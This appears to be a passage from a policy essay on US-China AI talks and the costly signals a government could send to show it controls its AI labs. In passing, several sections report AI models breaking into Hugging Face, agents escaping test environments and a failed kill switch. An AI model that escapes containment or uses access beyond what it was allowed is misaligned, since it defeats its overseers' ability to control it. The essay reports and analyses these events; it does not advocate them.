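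The incident channel is different because a government cannot report an accident it doesn't know about. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took about a week to find out. California's new law requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, not to the federal officials who would contact Beijing. China has required companies since November 2025 to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but an AI that misbehaved inside a lab's own test might not count as one. If one government reports nothing, the other won't know whether no incident has happened or a lab has kept one quiet.

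How much control a government needs over its AI companies depends on what the talks are for. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of testing methods and safety techniques, with no concessions on either side, so neither government would rely on the other's companies to hold back. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, wants agreements that constrain both countries' AI development, which would require both governments to restrain their labs. An exchange of methods avoids the problem of control, but it could not produce a slowdown that neither country would make alone.

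Bessent's plans for the dialogue are closer to the modest design. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. American officials can share their own methods without permission, but they would need the labs' consent to share much of what the labs know.

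### Amodei's offer

On 12 September, less than two weeks before Xi's visit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" and described China in the same sentence as an autocratic country, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

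His terms for China were severe. He wanted Washington to keep its limits on chip sales, block sales of chip-making equipment, and act against distillation, chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. *Deep mutual distrust* cites an estimate that China already had only a seventh of America's computing power.

China's Foreign Ministry answered two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Both complained of hostile intent, and the newspaper also objected to the chip controls that Amodei wanted to tighten. The state-linked account Yuyuantantian questioned whether Anthropic could make OpenAI or xAI slow down too, which neither the ministry nor the newspaper did in their reported replies.

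Trump rejected the idea at once. He said that America was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". His answer is evidence that unequal capability is an obstacle, since he did not want to risk the American lead. It does not show that he could not have slowed the labs.

Amodei's proposal combined a slowdown, which the labs could carry out themselves, with tighter controls on China, which only the government could impose. Beijing therefore had reason to fear that it would get the controls without the slowdown. Something close to that happened when Trump refused to slow the labs and, on 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. There is no public evidence that Amodei's essay prompted the new rules, but a Chinese reader who had called it a containment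 plan would feel vindicated.

The labs offered some voluntary restraint. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman told the UN Security Council OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. But a rival would need every leading lab to hold back. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each had an 80 percent chance of keeping a voluntary promise, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all four kept it would be 41 percent. In practice their decisions would be linked, since one lab's defection would push the others to follow. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause dangerous training, and no government could have held it to that pledge.

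The offer has some value for Beijing even without Trump's support. A lab that has publicly asked for limits would find it awkward to fight a law imposing them, which weakens the Chinese view that capital would defeat any restraint. It does not refute that view, because only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the strict regime that Amodei and Altman want, as Roytburg notes. Trump's refusal also makes it harder to believe that Amodei was speaking for Washington.

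In the Japanese chip agreement, the promise that companies signed themselves held better than the one that only Tokyo made, which suggests how an offer like Amodei's could become more valuable. But those companies had signed with the US Commerce Department, which could punish them. No government backed Amodei's offer, so Beijing would have had nobody to hold responsible if a lab backed out.

### Who can commit

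Americans who took part in the 2024 talks complain that Chinese delegates repeat prepared talking points and may have no authority to negotiate. *Deep mutual distrust* quotes Seth Center as saying that China's "scripted" diplomacy does not suit an issue as new and fluid as AI.

His complaint is about the delegates' authority to negotiate, not their government's control over companies. A diplomat who has to follow a script may still represent a government that could shut down a lab the same day. The American experts in Geneva may have been freer to discuss the technology, but no law allowed their government to cap a training run.

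Several Chinese bodies oversee AI, so American officials struggle to work out whom to negotiate with. This division also makes control harder, because the same bodies would have to enforce any agreement. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Party may be ready to set up a leading group on AI. Such groups, often chaired by Xi, make decisions across agencies. One for AI would give Washington a clear counterpart. The theory of fragmented authority implies that it would also make enforcement more likely, at least while Xi paid attention.

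MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, who sits on the Party's highest body, the Politburo Standing Committee. He could probably commit the Chinese government to more than a diplomat could. The industry analyst Paul Triolo warned that sending someone so senior would help only if both sides also brought technical expertise, including from the labs.

Washington has a similar problem. Bessent leads its side, but the Commerce Department tests models and controls chip exports. After Shenzhen he had to play down his differences over chips with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". His statement supports the view that Trump can settle a dispute inside his administration, but it isn't evidence of whether the labs would follow Trump's instructions.

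Chinese officials have doubts too. In September, after OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its agents had escaped their test environment, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control". The phrase refers to humans losing control of AI, rather than Washington losing control of OpenAI. The warning does support a narrower worry about whether officials can see what AI companies are doing, because they can learn little from a lab that has lost track of its own agents.

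Academics and retired officials from the two countries also meet informally, in what are known as track-two dialogues. China wants more of these, and participants say they prepare the way for formal talks. American officials are sceptical and allege that China sends spies to the meetings. Their objection is about hostile intent, so it would remain even if Beijing had perfect control over Chinese labs.

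### Control and the other causes of distrust

The table sorts some statements made around the talks by the cause of distrust they support. The quotations of Pakistan's foreign minister and of Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, come from Roytburg and *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

| Speaker | Statement | Cause it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yuyuantantian | Washington must prove that its rules bind American companies | Perceived control |
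| Bessent, September | America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause" | Doubt about willingness, with companies and state treated as one |
| Pakistan's foreign minister | Safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology" | Chip controls |
| Bessent, November | American labs must keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models | Unequal capability and hostile intent |
| Chen Yixin | "Hostile forces" use AI to spread political rumours | Hostile intent |
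| American critics of the talks | Beijing has often dissembled about arms control | Hostile intent and weak verification |

The last entry comes from ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), where one contributor reports the critics' view and adds that verification would be a problem for any agreement. Only Yuyuantantian's demand is clearly about control over companies. But counting public statements is a poor way to rank the causes, since officials have more to gain from accusing a rival of bad faith than from discussing its administrative law.

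The American and Chinese governments reached understandings about their militaries in 2024 and 2026 even though American chip controls were in force, computing power was very unequal, each side suspected the other's motives and neither could verify the other's military practices. In 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the leaders met. None of these conditions therefore rules out every agreement.

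The American and Chinese governments have not agreed on anything that would restrain their AI labs. Such an agreement would require control over companies, which their military understandings did not. It would also require them to give up far more, and neither government has clearly wanted it. Doubts about control over the labs could explain the lack of an agreement, but the two governments' reluctance could explain it equally well.

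There is better evidence that unequal capability affected China's willingness to talk. China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in areas where it thinks it is behind, and it often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. *Deep mutual distrust* reports that, according to an adviser to the Chinese government, Beijing may no longer feel it needs that condition because Chinese labs have released a run of impressive models since April. If the adviser is right, China became more willing to talk as its labs caught up, without any change in how it judged Washington's control over American labs.

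Perceived control may also affect distrust indirectly, by making a company's actions look like evidence of its government's intentions. Around the May summit, Washington imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies whose satellite pictures had helped Iran attack American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). An American who thinks Chinese companies act for the state would conclude that Beijing had helped to attack American troops, while one who thinks they often act for themselves would want to know whether Beijing knew. Distillation raises the same question. So some of the distrust that the table lists under hostile intent may begin as a judgement about control.

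### Whether either government wants restraint

Trump offered a simpler explanation on the morning he received Xi at the White House. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." If neither government wants to restrain its labs, it matters little how much control each has over them.

Much evidence supports this claim. Two days earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Chinese labs are as intent on building superintelligence as American ones. Chinese state media attacked Amodei's slowdown as a ploy to hold China back. Xi sounded more cautious in Washington, where he called for AI to stay "always under human control", but a government could say that while its labs trained models as fast as they could.

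The model from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. If there is only a 10 percent chance that a government is willing to keep its promise, raising the chance that it can stop its companies from 40 to 90 percent lifts the chance of compliance from 4 to 9 percent. In that section's example, even a rival that was fairly relaxed about being cheated needed a 64 percent chance of compliance.

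But the two governments' reluctance is partly a response to each other. Bessent's stated reason for not pausing was that China wouldn't. He may have been using China as an excuse, as American companies have when opposing regulation. If he meant it, though, evidence that Beijing would and could restrain its labs might make Washington more willing to restrain its own.

Willingness can also change much faster than the power to enforce a rule. The Trump administration came into office opposed to restrictions on frontier labs, but within about two months of the Mythos announcement it had agreed to talks with China and issued an order inviting labs to submit their models for testing. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University thinks the two sides may need "some accident or crisis" before they take concrete steps together. If one happened, both might suddenly want a limit on training, and each would have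 to judge within days how much control the other had over its labs.

Trump's claim is also too broad, because some restraints would suit both governments now. Neither wants a terrorist to use AI to build a biological weapon. The same ChinaFile contributor suggests that Washington and Beijing might begin by agreeing to screen orders for synthetic DNA or to build safeguards into models. Even that would require each government to make private companies check their customers or change their products.

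## Actions that could show a rival that a government controls its AI companies

If Washington announced that it could halt any training run in the United States, Beijing would learn almost nothing, because a government without that power would have just as much reason to claim it. A rival can learn more from an action than from a claim, but only if a government without the power would find the action impossible or too burdensome. Economists and political scientists call such an action a costly signal.

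### When an action proves something

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) works out the logic for employers who cannot tell in advance which applicants will be productive. In its simplest example, some workers are worth twice as much to an employer as others, and schooling costs them half as much. An employer can then offer the higher wage only to people with a certain amount of schooling, and set that amount so that only the more productive workers find it worth getting. Schooling works as a signal because it costs those workers less, even if it teaches them nothing.

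The same reasoning applies if the workers are replaced with two governments, one that controls its AI labs and one that does not. A rival's trust is worth 5 to each government because the rival's labs will then hold back. To earn that trust, a government has to make a leading lab withdraw a model. The government with control orders the withdrawal and loses 3 in sales and prestige. The government without control has to win the lab's cooperation with subsidies and favours, which raises its total loss to 8. Only the government with control gains by acting, so a rival that sees the withdrawal can infer that the government controls its labs.

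Small changes to these invented numbers can ruin the signal:

| Value of trust | Cost with control | Cost without control | Who acts | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 8 | Only the government with control | That the government has control |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | Both governments | Nothing |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | Both governments | Nothing |

An action shows control only if a government with control would gain more from the rival's trust than it would lose by acting, while a government without control would lose more than it would gain. When those losses are 3 and 4, respectively, the lab asks little in return for cooperating, perhaps because it already wanted to delay the model. A rival who understood this would stop treating withdrawals as a reason for trust, and then neither government would have a reason to order one.

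Raising the value of trust to 10 has the same effect. A sacrifice large enough to support a promise about one model may therefore be too small to support a promise about all large training runs. Patell and Guest (2026) describe an extreme version of this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If such AI would let one country dominate the rest, an aggressive government would accept almost any ordinary sacrifice to look harmless until it had the AI.

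*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make a signal credible. It can sink costs before the rival responds, for example by spending money to mobilise troops, or it can tie its hands, which means arranging to suffer afterwards if it goes back on its word. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment, since voters may punish them for backing down. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands. Fearon finds it puzzling that leaders sometimes bluff in real crises despite this reasoning.

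Tying hands, or committing in advance to a penalty, suits a government that controls its labs because it will seldom incur the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 if any lab breaks a training cap. A government with control might expect a breach 10 percent of the time, for an average penalty of 1. A government without control might expect a breach 60 percent of the time, for an average penalty of 6. If the rival's trust is worth 5, only the government with control would accept the commitment.

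But someone has to impose the penalty for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. China's leaders face no competitive elections. The two governments would therefore probably have to write the penalty into the agreement.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They add two kinds of signal to Fearon's. Instalment costs recur, as when a government accounts for the AI chips in its data centres year after year. Reducible costs come up front but can be recovered later, as when a government invests in AI models that are easier to interpret. They also warn that private companies' interests may conflict with those of their home country.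 Signals about AI are therefore harder to read than troop movements, because a rival has to judge the companies as well as the government.

### Six possible signals

A government could try at least six actions to show that it controls its AI companies. The table compares how burdensome each action would be with and without that control.

| Action | Cost to a government with control | Extra cost to one without it |
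|---|---|---|
| Halting a national champion's model | Lost sales and prestige | Open defiance, or defeat in court |
| Licensing large training runs | Staff, testing and slower work | Unlicensed runs that expose its weakness |
| Putting inspectors inside labs | A risk of leaks | Labs that hide work or refuse entry |
| Publishing penalties | Admitting that a lab broke the rules | Fines that companies ignore |
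| Rehearsing a stop order | A few hours of idle chips | A public failure |
| Letting foreigners verify computing use | Exposed military and commercial secrets | A rival finding runs its own officials had missed |

Beijing could order DeepSeek, a national champion, to withhold its next model. Outsiders would notice if DeepSeek had already announced the model, but they might suspect that it wasn't ready. Withdrawing a model that customers already pay for would be more convincing, and Washington did this when it took Anthropic's best models off the market. Such a halt proves that a government controls products but doesn't prove that it controls training. It may also make the government look more threatening, since the army or an intelligence agency could keep using the model after everyone else has lost it.

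A licensing system for training runs would show that officials can intervene before a model exists. China already has chatbot licensing assessments and an algorithm registry, as Werbach (2025) notes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, but a licence to offer a chatbot does not cover training one. If Beijing or Washington published a list of approved training runs, a rival could compare the list with its own estimates of where the chips are. Published refusals would be the most informative, because after forty approvals and no refusals, outsiders could not tell whether the companies were careful or the agency would approve anything. A licensing agency could also demand military help in return for approval, so the law would need to specify the grounds for refusal.

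Washington's current testing scheme has the opposite problem, because outsiders can hardly see it. In August 2026 the White House said it had finished its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Officials may have good reasons to hide the tests, but they could publish what companies must do and which models failed.

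Placing inspectors inside AI labs would help a government see what its companies are doing, but it would not prove that the government could stop them. A rival would learn little from the inspectors' presence unless it could read their reports or talk to them. Their presence would also be weaker evidence of control if a lab could remove them. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Commerce Department's testers examine early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, but a company that gives access by agreement may be able to withdraw it. Inspectors could also make the labs look more dangerous to a rival, because a government with staff in every lab would know which discoveries its military could use.

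A rival learns most from a published penalty when officials found the breach themselves, because this shows that they can detect violations as well as punish them. A fine that follows a company's own confession shows much less. Small fines are also weaker evidence of control. California's law on frontier AI caps fines at $1 million per violation, which a lab that raises billions of dollars could treat as a minor business expense. Fines that follow a published scale are among the less threatening signals, but arbitrary fines suggest that officials could punish a lab for anything, including refusing to work for the army.

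Each government could rehearse a stop order by letting its rival choose a lab and a day, then halting all training at that lab on that day. A six-hour drill at a lab that rents 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each would waste only $1.8 million. A government might pass one drill by luck, but if its orders worked at only half of its labs and the rival picked a lab at random each time, it would have about a 3 percent chance of passing five in a row. A rehearsal would also be less alarming than most of the alternatives, because it shows that a government can stop its labs without showing much power to direct them.

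The drill's low cost is also its main weakness. At the same price, a 90-day halt would waste $648 million, and the lab might lose its lead. Obeying for six hours is poor evidence that the lab would obey for 90 days. CSET recommends that policymakers include costly signals in tabletop exercises with competitor nations. This would be a cheap way to find out how a rival would interpret a drill before holding one.

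Foreign verification of computing use would be the most convincing signal, because the rival would not have to take the government's word. Its inspectors could count chips, measure electricity use and compare both with the declared training runs. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes commitment and costly signalling as two ways institutions may influence states. An inspection agency could do both, since joining would be expensive and other states would notice if a government left. If the inspectors could also visit military data centres, verification might make a government look less threatening, which is harder to say of the other five actions. Governments are also less likely to accept verification than any of the others. In the chemical weapons talks, even the United States retreated from inspections "anywhere, anytime" after the Soviet Union agreed to them.

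### Beijing and the sale of Manus

Beijing's reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus is the clearest recent example of its power over an AI company. Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in China and later moved to Singapore, where its parent re-incorporated (Quartz, 2026). The sale had closed in December 2025, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2026).

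In March, China stopped two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country (The Next Web, *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*). On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited Meta's investment in Manus and told both companies to withdraw from the deal. Crellin (2026) quotes the one-line order in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

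Both companies obeyed China's order. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June. In August, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (China Daily, 2026) reported that Manus would become an independent company again, and called the reversal rare.

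The order had a downside for China. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted it would "send a chill" through the country's AI sector. International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, thought founders would conclude that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Some founders may now start their companies elsewhere.

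This is strong evidence that Beijing can stop a deal. The sale had closed, the company had moved abroad and the buyer, Meta, was one of the richest companies in the world. A government without much leverage would probably have met open refusal. Some of Beijing's leverage came from the billions of dollars a year that Meta earns from Chinese advertisers, and Beijing would not have that leverage over a Chinese lab conducting a secret training run. But it could still impose a travel ban on the lab's founders.

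The order is much weaker evidence of whether Beijing would keep a promise of restraint. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the deal had apparently raised concerns about the transfer of advanced technology. Undoing the deal kept that technology in China, whereas a promise of restraint would require China to give some up. A government with no intention of restraining its labs would have had the same reason to block the sale.

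American officials also had reason to find the episode threatening, because a state that can keep founders in the country until they undo a sale could also keep them there until they agree to work for the army. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that observers saw the order partly as a bargaining chip before the May summit. An American who saw it that way would have learned about Beijing's negotiating tactics but very little about its control over AI training.

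Beijing could send a better signal by withdrawing a successful Chinese model from both Chinese and foreign customers for safety reasons. That would hurt China's AI industry without keeping technology from the United States.

### OpenAI stops its own training

In August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's own "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model escaped from a restricted environment.

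A lab that pauses during a race loses ground, so these decisions are some evidence that OpenAI will give up progress for safety. But OpenAI may have given up less than it seemed to. In September, Siddiqui (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A lab that needs its chips for paying customers loses less by pausing training, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much less.

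The pauses provide almost no evidence of how much power Washington has. OpenAI decided when to stop and when to resume, and no federal law would clearly have let the government overrule it. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Even if they had all agreed, the government would not have been enforcing the pause. A Chinese analyst who credited Washington with OpenAI's restraint would therefore expect too much from an American promise.

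OpenAI's experience is relevant to whether a lab could carry out a government's stop order. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in September. Two months later, OpenAI described a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI currently gives that instruction itself, but a government could require every lab to install such a system and could use it in drills.

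Some of OpenAI's other proposals could become law more directly. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. If a regulator had to approve that documentation, OpenAI's internal practice would become close to a licensing requirement.

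### A law to block risky training

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving Washington the power that it lacks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law:

- risk assessments
- mandatory testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the labs
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a managed pace for the whole industry

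*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, under which the government could block a company from training, releasing or internally using a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

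Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, but he argues that voluntary limits are not enough because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. He also said that Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on its successors and had delayed training its next model from November to January. Like OpenAI's pauses, these steps show what a company is willing to do.

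Other labs made similar appeals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The labs had signed an accord at the White House in September to "self-police", but no law had followed. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the labs' first request for rules, also in September, as a test of the government's "willingness and ability" to act, and by December Washington had yet to show either.

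Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell one family of models, while companies that build many small custom models cannot. In October he had made a related complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill classed any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier system, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates reply that smaller models can also be dangerous, particularly when anyone can download and modify them.

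Sacks was defending start-ups, but his objection also matters for the credibility of an American promise. Suppose each company under a law has a 98 percent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that they all comply is 90 percent with five companies but less than 2 percent with 200. A narrow law would be much easier to keep, though it might miss important models. For example, a law that applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations would not have covered DeepSeek-R1.

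Passing Amodei's law would be a weaker signal of government control than its supporters might hope. The leading labs asked for such rules, so a Chinese analyst who thinks companies write America's laws would have predicted this one. Congress could pass it even if Congress could never force rules on a lab that objected. The analyst would learn more the first time the government blocked a training run that a leading lab badly wanted, and then won in court.

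The law may not be enacted under President Trump. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of both houses and would show unusual determination, but the officials enforcing the law would still report to the president who vetoed it.

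### How a rival can misread a signal

Even an expensive action can fail to persuade a rival who thinks the government staged it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard it is to send a convincing signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show. A lab and its government could easily agree to "halt" a model that the lab had already decided to delay. Letting the rival choose the lab and the date would prevent most such staging, so an unannounced drill could be more convincing than a dramatic ban.

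A rival may also mistake a safety measure for industrial policy, especially when it is an export control, like Washington's restriction on Anthropic's models, or comes with tighter chip controls, as in Amodei's proposal. If Beijing stopped its labs from publishing their best models, Americans might conclude that it wanted to keep the models for itself. A government could make its purpose clearer by accepting a loss that industrial policy would never require, such as denying the models to its own army and domestic customers.

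Beijing's treatment of Ant Group and Washington's blacklisting of Anthropic showed that both governments can punish companies that defy them, and made both governments look more dangerous. Neither action showed that officials could detect a forbidden training run in progress. To show that, a government would have to intervene early, using information its own inspectors had gathered.

A rival can also mistake a company's own decision for a government order. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An analyst who assumes this might take a lab's voluntary pause as proof that Washington had ordered it.

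A signal can also go out of date. Patell and Guest point out that most theories of signalling assume that a government's character stays the same, but governments change their leaders and aims. Monthly verification guards against this better than a single grand gesture, because the rival will notice when the verification stops.

A rival's leaders and intelligence agencies may look at different evidence when they judge a signal. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) found that leaders judged adversaries' intentions largely by their own theories and their impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities. A Chinese agency might therefore spend months checking American computing records while Xi formed his view from how the heads of the labs behaved towards Trump at the White House dinner in September.
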